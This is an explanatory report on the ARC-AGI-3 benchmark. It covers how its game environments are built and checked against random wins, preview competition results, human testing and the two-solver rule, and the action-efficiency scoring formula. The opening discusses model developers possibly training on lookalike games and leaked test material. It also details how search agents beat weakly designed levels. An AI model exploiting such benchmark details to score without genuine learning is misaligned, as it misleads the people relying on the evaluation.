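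The foundation's best protection against such training is that the hidden environments are out-of-distribution relative to the public set. They may still resemble a company's training data, because if the company generates enough varied games, some will share mechanics with the hidden environments by chance.

Its other protection is to choose carefully whose models it tests. For commercial APIs, the testing policy requires monthly revenue above $10 million, on the reasoning that companies with many customers need models that work well in general. The requirement may discourage a company from building a model only for the test, but it gives the company no reason to leave games like those in the test out of a much larger training programme, especially since a high score is good publicity.

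The foundation therefore cannot rule out lookalike training. It already has evidence that a leading model's training data included ARC material, because Gemini 3 used the ARC colour code. Outside evidence on ARC-AGI-3 is ambiguous. In the list by Zeng and colleagues, no model whose training data ended before the launch in March 2026 scored above 7.8% on the semi-private set. Opus 5, whose data ended in May, scored 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra, whose data ended in April, scored 62.7%. Both could have learned from material about the public environments, but they were also newer and generally more capable.

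Tests released after a model's training data ended provide a better check. *DiG-bench* came out in August 2026, four months after Astra's training data ended. Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at its highest reasoning effort and with only a basic harness. These games use short strings of text, so practice on coloured grids alone is unlikely to explain the result. Practice on a wide range of interactive puzzles could still account for part of it.

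## How environments are built and checked against luck

A player can win a level by chance, even in an unfamiliar environment. Such a win is not evidence of learning, so the ARC Prize Foundation makes the later levels hard to win by accident and tests each environment before release with software that plays at random. A preview competition in 2025 exposed the problem when simple search programs completed more levels than agents built on language models.

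### The studio and its engine

The foundation set up its own game studio to produce the environments. *ARC-AGI-3* credits 17 developers, who worked under lead designer Hunter Henry. An engineer built tools to automate parts of the work. ARC Prize emphasised at the launch that people designed every environment by hand.

Each environment goes through four stages:

1. Specification: the developer describes the idea and the team reviews it before anyone builds it, when changes are still cheap.
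2. Internal: the developer builds a prototype and tries it out on colleagues.
3. External: members of the public play it, and it moves on only if it meets the foundation's standard for human performance.
4. Done: the environment is ready for the foundation to place in the public, semi-private or fully private set.

The foundation at first expected each developer to finish one environment before starting another. This was inefficient because thinking up, building, testing and revising an environment take different amounts of time. The studio produced the most when each developer had three or four environments in progress at different stages.

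Finding ideas for games was often harder than programming them. Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, helped with early concepts, and ARC Prize also asked the public for suggestions. It wanted fun games that took five to ten minutes to play, and encouraged mechanics such as hidden state, long-term planning and other agents that the player has to avoid or get past.

The studio began with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too heavy and slow to keep up with the designers' changes. It then wrote its own engine in Python, aiming for at least 1,000 frames per second. Automated testing requires this speed, although playing a turn-based game does not. If each action produces one frame, a million random actions take about 17 minutes at 1,000 frames per second, compared with more than four and a half hours at 60, a common frame rate for video games.

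The developer documentation in ARC Prize's *Actions* explains how to program an environment. The developer draws sprites, small blocks of coloured cells, and places copies of them on a grid to make each level. A copy can have a different colour or rotation from the original. The developer writes the rules in a function called "step". After every action, the engine runs this function repeatedly until it reports that the action is complete, so one action can produce a whole animation. All environments share this structure, so the studio can use the same testing software on all of them.

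### Rules for designing levels

Every environment must have at least six levels and several mechanics. The studio considers it a mistake to build an environment around one mechanic and only make the levels bigger. In a maze that grew from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 cells, for example, the player would learn everything in the first level and then only have to search for longer. A program could also solve every level with the same route-finding method.

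A level's difficulty should come from combining things the player learned earlier, and designers may not create it by making the rules obscure. In ls20, for example, the symbol, the refills, the colours and the hidden map are not difficult on their own, but by the end the player has to visit the right objects in the right order, partly from memory, before the gauge runs out.

The first level takes the place of instructions and is meant to be easy, so the foundation accepts that a random player will sometimes win it.

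Adding mechanics also protects the later levels against luck, because each new property multiplies the number of possible situations. Suppose that a map has 50 squares the player can reach and a symbol with four possible shapes:

| Properties that matter | Possible situations |
|---|---|
| Position and shape | 50 × 4 = 200 |
| The same, with four colours | 800 |
| The same, with four rotations | 3,200 |
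| The same, with three refills that are each used or unused | 25,600 |

Between the first row and the last, a person has to learn only three more facts, while a program that tries everything has to work through 128 times as many situations.

### The preview competition

The foundation released three environments in July 2025, well before it had finished the full set, and invited developers to build agents for them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* names Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as its partner. The prizes were small, $7,500 in total, and ARC Prize listed stress-testing the new games among the goals. It received 12 entries and tested eight of them on three hidden environments. ARC Prize published these results for the leading entries:

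| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search, guided by a neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Search, with a map of visited states | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search, with a map of visited states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play, guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
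| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model; often crashed | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The competition ranked agents by levels completed, so the four search programs took the top four places. The score, which compared their actions with people's, gave a different order. Fluxonian completed fewer than half as many levels as Blind Squirrel but scored higher because it used about a ninth as many actions.

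Dries Smit of Tufa Labs built StochasticGoose in two weeks. The agent's documentation, Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, describes how it plays:

1. A neural network looks at the frame and estimates, for every key and every cell the agent could click, how likely that action is to change the frame.
2. The agent picks an action at random, favouring those with high estimates.
3. It records whether the frame changed and trains the network on its records, which can hold 200,000 different combinations of frame and action.
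4. When it reaches a new level, it deletes the records and resets the network.

Because of the last step, StochasticGoose carried nothing over from one level to the next, so it could not combine earlier lessons. It still completed two of the three hidden environments, which means those two did not enforce the studio's design rule that later levels should require this.

In the preview, the agent could tell with certainty when a click had done nothing. Smit explains in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) that an action with no effect left the whole frame unchanged, including the gauge that counts down the remaining moves. In the current environments, according to Smit, the gauge moves even when an action does nothing else, so simply comparing frames no longer works. The method still works if the agent detects the gauge and ignores it, as the agent in Rudakov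 and colleagues' entry, Explore It Till You Solve It, was already programmed to do.

### Which environments gave way to search

ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search". Rudakov and colleagues later published results that indicate which ones. They fixed a bug that had trapped their agent in loops during the competition, then ran it five times on all six environments, for up to eight hours each time.

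The agent does not learn. It divides the frame into single-coloured shapes and first clicks those that look most like buttons. It keeps a map of every state it has reached and heads for the nearest action it has not yet tried.

| Environment | Controls | Levels solved in at least one run | Median actions per solved level |
|---|---|---|---|
| as66 | Keys and clicks | 9 of 9 | 39 to 3,400 |
| lp85 | Clicks | 8 of 8 | 143 to 17,000 |
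| vc33 | Clicks | 8 of 9 | 7 to 69,000 |
| sp80 | Keys and clicks | 3 of 8 | 227 to 39,000 |
| ft09 | Clicks | 3 of 10 | 125 to 20,000 |
| ls20 | Keys | 2 of 8 | 124 to 3,200 |

Rudakov and colleagues found that the agent did best in vc33 and as66, where the shapes that stood out were also the ones that responded. A player can click on 4,096 cells in vc33, but an agent that clicks only on distinct shapes has far fewer choices. The agent needed a median of nine actions for the first level and seven for the second.

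ls20 offers just four actions, but the agent never got past its second level. The number of states grew too large once the symbol had a colour as well as a shape. ft09 has the same problem in another form, because the player changes the colours of many tiles. Nine tiles with two possible colours can form 512 patterns, while 25 such tiles can form more than 33 million. A player who understands the clues can work out the right pattern without trying the others.

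Smit considers the 4,096 possible clicks the main reason the final version is almost impossible to solve by brute force. The preview results suggest that this number matters less than it seems, since search succeeded in three environments with clicking and failed early in one without it. Smit also notes that an environment takes between a few hundred and a thousand actions, and long sequences are harder to overcome because an agent cannot shorten them just by recognising buttons.

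In a shorter test of up to 4,000 actions per environment, a purely random agent completed six levels of the three hidden environments. Fluxonian, which used the language model GPT-4.1, had completed five in the official test. In 2025, therefore, the number of levels completed could not distinguish an agent that reasoned from one that did not. Random play was not necessarily the better strategy, because Fluxonian scored much higher than most search programs.

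### Random runs and recordings

Automated testing now covers every environment. The software first checks that an environment loads, starts and runs properly on the platform. It then plays at random in three stages:

| Length | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 actions | To confirm that no level can be won by accident |
| 1,000,000 actions | To confirm that random play wins no level after the first |
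| 1,000,000 actions across all levels | To find crashes, invalid frames and errors in the hidden state |

The last run is fuzzing, a standard way to find bugs by feeding a program random input. Random players do things no designer would think to test, such as pressing the same key hundreds of times to move into a wall.

The length of an attempt affects how well a million random actions can detect luck. If a player can take 100 actions before losing, a million actions amount to 10,000 attempts. A level that random play wins once in 10,000 attempts on average then has about a 63% chance of being won at least once during the run, and a 37% chance of passing. Even if the run produces no wins, the studio can be 95% confident only that the chance of a random win is below about 1 in 3,300 per attempt. Random runs therefore catch levels that are easy to win by luck, but they cannot confirm that a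 level meets the foundation's limit of 1 in 10,000.

Developers also supply recordings of games they have won and lost. The software replays the recorded actions and checks that the game ends the same way. Since the environments are deterministic, a different ending means somebody has changed a rule or introduced a bug. ARC Prize has issued new versions of 15 public environments after release, including vc33 and sp80, and replaying an old recording can show whether an update has accidentally made a level impossible to win.

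### From a state graph to a win probability

For a more exact answer, the software builds a graph of the level. Each node is a state, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. It starts from the opening state, tries each available action, and repeats this for every new state it finds.

The software identifies each state by a short code calculated from the frame and the hidden variables. If two routes lead to the same state, the codes match and the software merges them into one node, which avoids repeated work. With four keys, there are 1,048,576 sequences of ten actions, but in an empty 8-by-8 room without a gauge, they can lead to at most 64 positions. An action that changes nothing becomes an arrow back to the same node. The software stops when it has explored the whole graph or reached a limit on time, actions, nodes or arrows.

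The studio accepts a level only if random play wins it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The calculation is simplest when a level has four possible actions, exactly one winning sequence, and no way to recover from a mistake. The chance of guessing right is then one in four at each step:

| Length of the winning sequence | Chance of guessing it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 actions | 1 in 1,024 | Fails |
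| 6 actions | 1 in 4,096 | Fails |
| 7 actions | 1 in 16,384 | Passes |

Clicks are harder to guess, although larger targets are easier to hit. A random click hits a particular cell once in 4,096 tries and a button of 5 by 5 cells about once in 164. A level that required only one click on such a button would therefore fail the check against luck. Requiring clicks on two such buttons in the right order would lower the chance to about 1 in 26,800, and the level would pass.

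Most levels are more forgiving than this, because several routes lead to a win and the player can correct mistakes. The graph makes it possible to take all of these routes into account. A state's win probability is the average of the probabilities of the states that its actions lead to, with one action fewer remaining:

> P(s, k) = the average of P(T(s, a), k − 1) over all available actions a

Here k is the number of actions left, and T(s, a) is the state that follows when the player takes action a in state s. The probability is 1 in a winning state, and 0 in any other state if no actions are left.

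Take a corridor of three squares. The player starts on square A, square B is next to it, and the exit is beyond B. The right key moves the player towards the exit and the left key moves it back, while up and down do nothing. The following table lists the chance of reaching the exit by random play:

| Actions left | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 9/64 | 29/64 |

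For example, a player on A with three actions left moves to B with probability 1/4 and stays on A with probability 3/4. The chance of winning is 1/4 × 3/8 + 3/4 × 1/16 = 9/64, or about 1 in 7. With only two actions it would be 1 in 16, so the extra action more than doubles the chance. A player with unlimited actions would eventually reach the exit, so a win probability is meaningful only if something ends the attempt, such as an empty gauge or the loss of the last life.

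Many levels have too many states for the software to explore completely, but it can still calculate upper and lower limits on the probability that random play wins. Suppose random play reaches a known win in 1 of 50,000 attempts and enters the unexplored part of the graph in 1 of 20,000. If none of the attempts that enter the unexplored part win, the probability of winning is 1 in 50,000. If all of them do, it is about 1 in 14,300, which is still low enough for the level to pass.

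The result also depends on how the random agent chooses its moves. The sample agent in the developer documentation first chooses a type of action and then, if the type is a click, a cell. In an environment with four keys and clicking, an agent that chose evenly among these five types would press any given key once in five turns on average. It would have a 1 in 3,125 chance of winning a level that required five particular key presses, so the level would fail the check. An agent that chose evenly among all 4,100 possible moves would press any given key once in 4,100 turns, and the same level would pass by a huge margin.

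### Why ls20's first level is an exception

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, random play has a chance of exactly 1 in 355 of winning the first level of ls20. That is about 28 times the limit for winning by luck, but the studio permits this on first levels.

People need about ten actions for this level. If only one sequence of ten actions won, the chance of guessing it would be about one in a million. The real figure is much higher because a player can take various routes, go back after a wrong move, and try again after losing a life. The three lives account for only a small part of the difference, since the chance of winning on each life is still about 1 in 1,064 if the lives are independent and equally likely to succeed.

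The figure is hard to reconcile with the 50,000-action run, which is supposed to confirm that no level can be won by accident. If an attempt at this level lasted about 100 actions, the run would include 500 attempts, with about a 76% chance that at least one would succeed. If applied strictly, the rule would therefore usually reject ls20, so the studio presumably makes an exception for first levels in this run too.

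The exception has little effect on the test as a whole. A player who wins the first level by luck still doesn't know how the game works when the second begins, and the first level counts least towards the score.

### Blind luck and informed search

The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to a player with no memory. A level that such a player would almost never win by luck can still be easy for an agent that remembers a great deal, as the best agents in the preview competition did.

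In a hypothetical level with four keys, seven correct presses in a row open a door, and any wrong press sends the player's block back to the start. Seven random presses have a 1 in 16,384 chance of opening the door, so the level passes the check against luck. But if the block visibly moves forward after each correct press, a program can find the sequence one position at a time. It rules out at most three wrong keys at each position, and each mistake adds one press plus the presses needed to return to that position. The program opens the door after 49 presses on average and 91 at most.

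The same weakness affects levels with clicks. Suppose the player has to click three of ten visible objects in the right order, and each object covers 16 cells. A random player has about a 1 in 17 million chance of succeeding. A program that clicks only on objects has at most 1,000 sequences to try, or 3,000 clicks.

The studio's own graphs could help detect such levels. Rudakov and colleagues' agent builds the same kind of graph as it plays, so the size of a level's graph roughly indicates how much work the agent would have to do. The software already records each graph's depth, how often routes merge and whether exploration is complete. Requiring a minimum graph size would directly test whether a level resists search, whereas the published limit covers only random play.

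The foundation's main defence against informed search is the scoring system, which counts each of those 91 presses as an action. Smit says the designers also made the environments much harder after the preview. Smit thinks an agent could still solve a first level by brute force, but getting past the second would take more computing power than anyone could reasonably use.

Later results fit this account. ARC Prize reports that all three winners of the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition, which ran until 30 June, used language models. One winner, Tufa Labs, had given up StochasticGoose's approach. The second-place agent, Reki, kept a small part of it. When clicks on a type of object never change anything, Reki stops clicking on such objects for the rest of the level. But the foundation changed the environments and the ranking at the same time, so these results do not show whether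 search failed because the levels were harder or because wasted actions were penalized more heavily.

Luck and brute force cannot explain the highest scores of late 2026, because a player has to be about as efficient as people to reach them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 99.9% on the semi-private set with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize.

Successful agents still search, but they do much of it outside the environment. Smit explains that The Duck, Tufa Labs' 2026 agent, writes a model of the game in code and uses a standard search algorithm to look for a winning route in it. Models in the Schema harness do much the same. This search is planning in the foundation's sense, because it can find a working route only if the agent has already learned the relevant rules.

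## Testing every environment on people

The ARC Prize Foundation tested candidate environments on members of the public before admitting them to ARC-AGI-3. Software can confirm that random play won't win a level, but human testing is needed to show that a newcomer can work it out. The foundation bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments on these tests. At the launch, it contrasted that figure with AI scores below 1%.

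### The test sessions

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation had tested hundreds of people at a time, with two or three months between rounds. The game developers needed faster feedback, so the foundation switched to small sessions every Monday, Wednesday and Friday at a test centre in San Francisco.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a session lasted 90 minutes, and participants got through about nine environments on average. They had one attempt at each environment. After 20 minutes they received a prompt to finish, and after 30 minutes the attempt ended. They could restart the current level at any time but could not go back to a completed one. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each environment they solved.

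The single attempt matters because the test is supposed to measure learning. The foundation already had records of people playing the 2025 preview online, but it could not be sure that these were first attempts, since some players might have tried a game anonymously before logging in. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* therefore ruled out using them for scoring and promised a controlled study of more than 200 people. More than twice that number eventually took part:

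| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants | 486 |
| Candidate environments | 414 |
| Attempts | 2,893 |
| Total playing time | 427.9 hours |
| Median length of an attempt | 7.4 minutes |
| Median length of a successful attempt | 8.1 minutes |
| Median length of an unsuccessful attempt | 5.9 minutes |

Some of the foundation's figures are inconsistent. ARC Prize reported 458 participants in a post of 14 April 2026, but the version of the technical paper dated 20 April gives 486. Neither document explains the difference. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness that stores what a model has seen, repeated the higher figure in October.

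The technical paper also states that ten people attempted each environment. That would make 4,140 attempts for 414 candidates, but the recorded total averages seven per candidate. The foundation may have dropped some candidates before ten people had tried them. It also counted only attempts that involved more than 30 actions and lasted less than 30 minutes, so the total leaves out some games that people started.

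The foundation excluded a small number of sessions in which participants rushed through the environments and abandoned hard ones for easier ones. It thought these participants had misunderstood the payment, but their behaviour made financial sense. Two easy environments took about 16 minutes and paid $10, while a hard one could take 20 minutes and paid at most $5. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, had already pointed out that participants in the previous test, which had the same session length and bonus, earned most by moving on quickly from hard puzzles.

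Leaving out hurried sessions and very short attempts probably raises the success rate, because someone who gives up after 25 actions doesn't count as having failed. The incentive to move on lowers it. At least half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes, long before the 20-minute prompt. Some of these will have ended because the session did, but many people evidently gave up on environments they might have solved with more patience.

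### The admission rule

An environment qualified for ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two people, working independently, completed every level on their first attempt. If fewer did, it went back to its developer.

To find out what had gone wrong, the studio first looked at how many people completed each level. A sudden drop suggested an unclear mechanic or a jump in difficulty. The staff then watched replays of that level to see what players tried and where they got stuck.

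The published results for the public environment su15 show a drop of this kind. Three of its 13 players completed all nine levels, and none of the others got past the fourth. Three complete solutions are enough under the rule, so such a drop does not by itself exclude an environment.

The 135 environments in ARC-AGI-3 are about a third of the 414 candidates. People did not necessarily fail at the other 279, because the foundation also screened environments for novelty and resistance to luck, and some candidates may have been early versions of environments that passed later.

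The human figure had to be 100% because the foundation revised or left out any environment its testers could not solve. Readers who want to know how well people play the environments need the completion rates instead.

### How many people finish

ARC Prize published completion rates for the 25 public environments in April. ARC Prize counts 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. The rates vary widely:

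| Environment | Plays | Complete solutions | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

lp85 has so many plays because it was already part of the 2025 preview. Without it, the overall rate is 45%. In 15 of the 25 environments, fewer than half of the players finished.

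Completing every level is a strict standard, however, and many people who failed came close. In bp35, four of the 12 players who failed completed eight of the nine levels. In lf52, four of 11 players completed all ten levels and another four completed nine. Across the public set, people completed 1,614 levels, a little under two thirds of all the levels in the environments they tried.

The introductory levels were not easy for everyone. In the five public environments with exactly ten plays each, seven of the 50 plays ended without a completed level.

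These results cover only the public environments, and fewer people may finish the hidden ones, which ARC Prize designed to be harder. But ARC Prize says that environments across the whole test typically have five or more solvers, as 16 of the 25 public ones did.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, an independent study, recruited 64 people online and collected 144 complete solutions, with at least one for every public environment. This shows that people other than the foundation's testers can finish them all, even bp35. But the conditions were easier than in the foundation's tests. Participants had up to an hour for each environment, and they first went through a tutorial on the controls and had to beat a practice game. Giving up on an environment ended the session, so participants could not skip a hard one and move on. The researchers analyzed only completed plays, so the study provides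 no completion rate to compare with the foundation's 42%.

### What two solvers out of ten can prove

Two complete solutions are good evidence that an environment makes sense. Random play almost never wins a level after the first, so people who complete every level must have worked out most of the rules. However, a hard environment may still get two complete solutions if its testers happen to include two of the few people who can solve it.

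Suppose that a share p of the population can solve an environment, and the foundation tests it on n people chosen at random. The environment passes unless nobody solves it or exactly one person does:

> Chance of passing = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If one person in ten can solve it and ten people try, there is a 34.9% chance that nobody succeeds and a 38.7% chance that exactly one person does. The remaining 26.4% is the chance of passing. Most public environments had between 10 and 15 testers, and additional testers make it easier to pass:

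| Share of people who can solve the environment | Chance of passing with 10 testers | Chance of passing with 14 testers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 10% | 26% | 42% |
| 20% | 62% | 80% |
| 30% | 85% | 95% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99% |

A second round of testing also raises an environment's chance of passing, even if the developer's revisions make it no easier. With ten new people in the second round, the chance of passing at least once is 46%, compared with 26% for a single round.

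The rule therefore keeps out most environments that almost nobody can solve, but admits a fair number that only a small minority can. With so few testers, the foundation can't tell exactly which ones these are. Two of 14 testers solved bp35, for example, so the true share of people who can solve it could be anywhere from about 2% to 43% (95% confidence interval).

The rule also makes hard environments look easier than they are. If one person in ten can solve an environment, a panel of ten will contain one solver on average. But the environment passes only if its panel has at least two solvers, and such panels average 2.3, so it looks as if nearly a quarter of people can solve it. The published completion rates have this bias if they come from the same plays that the foundation used to admit the environments. Testing the finished environments on new people would remove it. The bias is tiny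 for environments that half of all people can solve, since these nearly always pass.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes the same argument about the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. More than 300 candidate puzzles had fewer than two solvers. The post takes this as a sign that the designers often made puzzles too hard for most people, and that some of these would have passed by chance. It adds that a rule every candidate passed would be more reassuring, because the design process itself would then be reliable.

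For ARC-AGI-3, the public results suggest that such cases are a minority. Only four of the 25 environments had a completion rate below 25%.

The two-solver measure can differ greatly from average performance. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning by analogy, reports that at least two people solved 96% of its tasks, although average accuracy was 69%. One of the tasks that missed the threshold involves Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which one of six participants knew. It might have met the threshold if another participant had known the law. ARC-AGI-3 excludes such specialist knowledge, but its testers differ in other ways, such as how many games they have played.

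### The dispute over "100% solvable by humans"

In its defence, ARC Prize says it never claimed that every person can solve every environment. It explained in an April post that its claim means at least two people beat each environment, out of "a small uncontrolled panel of around ten members of the general public".

This standard makes sense for the foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can. If two untrained people solve an unfamiliar environment, then humans can acquire the skill it requires. Admitting only environments that most people can solve would leave out skills that many people have.

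Critics mainly object to comparing the human figure with AI scores. The Decoder's launch report, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, cautioned that people and machines "aren't measured on the same scale". The human figure is the share of environments that at least two people solved, regardless of how many actions they took, while an AI system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how efficiently.

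The human figures for the three ARC tests aren't comparable either. As the LessWrong post explains, the 98% listed for ARC-AGI-1 was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. The 100% listed for ARC-AGI-2 came from the two-solver rule. A reader of the leaderboard could conclude that ARC-AGI-2 was slightly easier for people, when it was harder.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the launch comparison "basically p-hacking", a term for trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The charge goes too far, since the foundation published its rule and nothing suggests that it tried several and kept the most flattering. momom2 is right that the human figure could hardly have been lower. But momom2's own rough estimate of an average person's score is 40% to 80%, which would still have been at least 40 times as high as any model's in March 2026. The comparison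 exaggerated the gap, but a fairer one would have led to the same conclusion at the time.

The foundation also compares a group of people with a single machine, which is a more lasting problem. A player with a 20% chance of solving any given environment would solve about 20% of them alone, but ten such players would solve about 62% under the two-solver rule. The foundation could apply the same rule to AI by running a model ten times and counting every environment that it solved at least twice.

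The tests also don't show that any one person could solve all 135 environments. At nine per session, a person would need 15 sessions to try them all. A perfect AI score, by contrast, requires one system to complete every level of every environment in the set. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, did this when it scored 100% under one test condition, whereas the foundation had shown only that people could solve the environments between them.

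The selection of environments also favours people. Suppose people can solve 50 of 100 candidate environments, a machine can also solve 50, and the two groups overlap only by chance. If the foundation keeps the 50 that people can solve, the machine will solve only about 25 of them, even though it matched people on the full hundred. This effect is far too small to explain scores below 1%, but it would matter in a close comparison.

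The choice of participants is another weakness. The post describes the study as "controlled", but ARC Prize controlled only the test conditions, not the make-up of the group. Although it reports a range of ages, incomes, jobs and levels of education, everyone it tested could get to a test centre in San Francisco and was willing to spend 90 minutes there for about $130.

If two San Francisco residents solve an environment, that shows people can solve it, but not what share of people can. The 42% completion rate might be quite different among older people, people who never play games, or people in another country. It might also be different among casual players, since paid testers may try harder.

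Other tests have avoided part of the problem by counting everyone, including people who did badly. *VISTA* describes the human study for AI GameStore, another collection of games, in which 106 people recruited online each played ten randomly assigned games for two minutes. The human reference for each game is the median score of all its players. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation decides how many actions a level should take using only the people who completed it, and only two people completed the last level of bp35.

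## Counting actions: how play is scored

An AI system's official ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes, compared with people who are also playing for the first time. The ARC Prize Foundation calls this score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray").

### Why actions are the unit

*ARC-AGI-3* lists several resources a player might use while learning: data, time, computing power and exposure to risk, such as losing a life. The foundation uses the number of actions as a proxy for all of them, which it calls an "opinionated decision".

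The number of actions a player takes is a fairly good proxy for both data and risk. The player learns something about the environment from each action, so the count roughly measures the experience in the denominator of Chollet's ratio. Fewer actions also mean fewer chances to lose. The count is only a rough measure of experience because all actions count equally, even though a player can learn much more from one that sets off a long animation than from one that bumps a block into a wall.

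The number of actions is a poor measure of time or computing power, since a model can calculate for an hour before pressing a key. But scoring by time or computing power would not have allowed a fair comparison with people. Time depends on the hardware, and there is no agreed way to compare the work of a brain with that of a data centre. ARC Prize once estimated that the energy a tester's brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity. The official leaderboard shows the cost of each AI run on a separate axis and leaves it out of the score.

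### Where the measure came from

In its August 2025 review of the preview, ARC Prize credited *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, a paper by Tsividis and colleagues from Josh Tenenbaum's laboratory. In theory-based reinforcement learning, an agent builds an explicit theory of a game's objects and rules and uses it to plan. ARC Prize borrowed the paper's method of comparing players, which plots levels completed against the running total of actions. The line climbs quickly when a player understands the rules and has long flat stretches when a player is guessing.

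The formula follows a measure from robot navigation called Success weighted by Path Length (SPL). For a single trip, it works like this:

> SPL = shortest possible route ÷ route taken, or 0 if the robot does not arrive

One way to score robot navigation is to divide the length of the shortest route by the distance travelled, so a robot that travels 20 metres to a place 10 metres away scores 0.5. RHAE also gives zero for failure and less for extra actions, but it compares the player's action count with the number people needed instead of the shortest solution. The shortest solution would be an unfair standard because only someone who already knows the rules can find it without exploring.

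In 2025, the foundation planned to score play by the simple ratio of human to AI actions, as SPL does. On 9 March 2026, about two weeks before the launch, it began squaring the ratio and giving later levels more weight, according to its toolkit's release notes (ARC Prize, 2026). Preview scores, such as StochasticGoose's 12.58%, are therefore not comparable with current ones.

### From action counts to a score

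The current calculation has five steps:

1. **Human baseline.** For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median. If the number of people is even, it takes the slower of the two in the middle. Third place is therefore the baseline whether four or five people finished.
2. **Level score.** It divides the human baseline by the agent's actions and squares the result. A level can earn at most 115%, and an uncompleted level earns nothing.
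3. **Weighting.** It averages the level scores within an environment, counting level 1 once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on.
4. **Completion cap.** The environment score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.
5. **Total.** The final score is the plain average over all environments, so each environment counts equally however many levels it has.

In symbols, with h for the human baseline and a for the agent's actions:

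> level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

Suppose an agent completes three of the six levels in an environment. It matches the human baseline on the first two and needs twice as many actions on the third:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
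| 4 to 6 | | Not completed | 0% | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 21 | 3.75 |

The environment score is 3.75 ÷ 21, or about 18%. The completion cap is 6 ÷ 21, or about 29%, so it doesn't lower the score here. If the agent had earned 115% on all three levels, the weighted average would be 33%, and the cap would reduce it to 29%.

### The reasons for each part

*ARC-AGI-3* justifies the squaring by arguing that a simple ratio is too generous. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit, making it hard to tell a nearly human-level player from a much worse one.

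| Agent's actions compared with the human baseline | Simple ratio | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 200% | 115% (capped) |
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 67% | 44% |
| Twice as many | 50% | 25% |
| 5 times as many | 20% | 4% |
| 10 times as many | 10% | 1% |

The foundation scores levels separately because they vary in length. In vc33, people need about 50 actions for level 6 but fewer than five for level 1. If the score used the total number of actions across the environment, five extra actions on level 6 would count for more than all the actions people need on level 1.

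Separate scoring has the opposite weakness, since a little exploration lowers the score sharply on a short level. Two extra actions reduce the score to 51% if the human baseline is five actions, but only to 92% if it is 50. The weights soften this effect where short levels come early. In an environment with six levels, the first makes up less than 5% of the score and the last almost 29%. The weights also limit how much an agent gains from a lucky win on the introductory level.

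The limit on level scores keeps a shortcut on one level from outweighing all the others. If people need 20 actions for a level and an agent finds a trick that takes two, the squared ratio is 100, so without the limit the agent would score 10,000% on that level.

### A misplaced bracket

The technical paper is inconsistent about this limit. Its text says a level can earn up to 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%.

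The paper's text is right, and its formula is wrong. ARC Prize's official documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio and then limits the score to 1.15. The toolkit's release notes also describe 115% as the limit on the level score, and *VISTA*, whose results come from the official scoring program, prints the formula with the limit outside the square. An agent therefore earns the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, rather than the 13% fewer that the paper's formula implies.

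### The revision of April 2026

The launch rules were stricter. As The Decoder reported in March, the second-best of ten first-time players set the human baseline, and the score for a level could not exceed 100%. The foundation left out the best player because one outstanding run might not be typical. On 14 April 2026, it changed the baseline to the median player and raised the limit to 115%.

Suppose five people complete a level in 10, 12, 20, 22 and 30 actions, and an agent needs 20. Under the old rule, the human baseline was 12 and the agent scored (12 ÷ 20)², or 36%. Under the new rule, the baseline is 20 and the agent scores 100%.

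ARC Prize said it changed the baseline because of luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and it could rule out the shortest solution however well they played afterwards. When the baseline was close to the best run, such a choice could determine the score.

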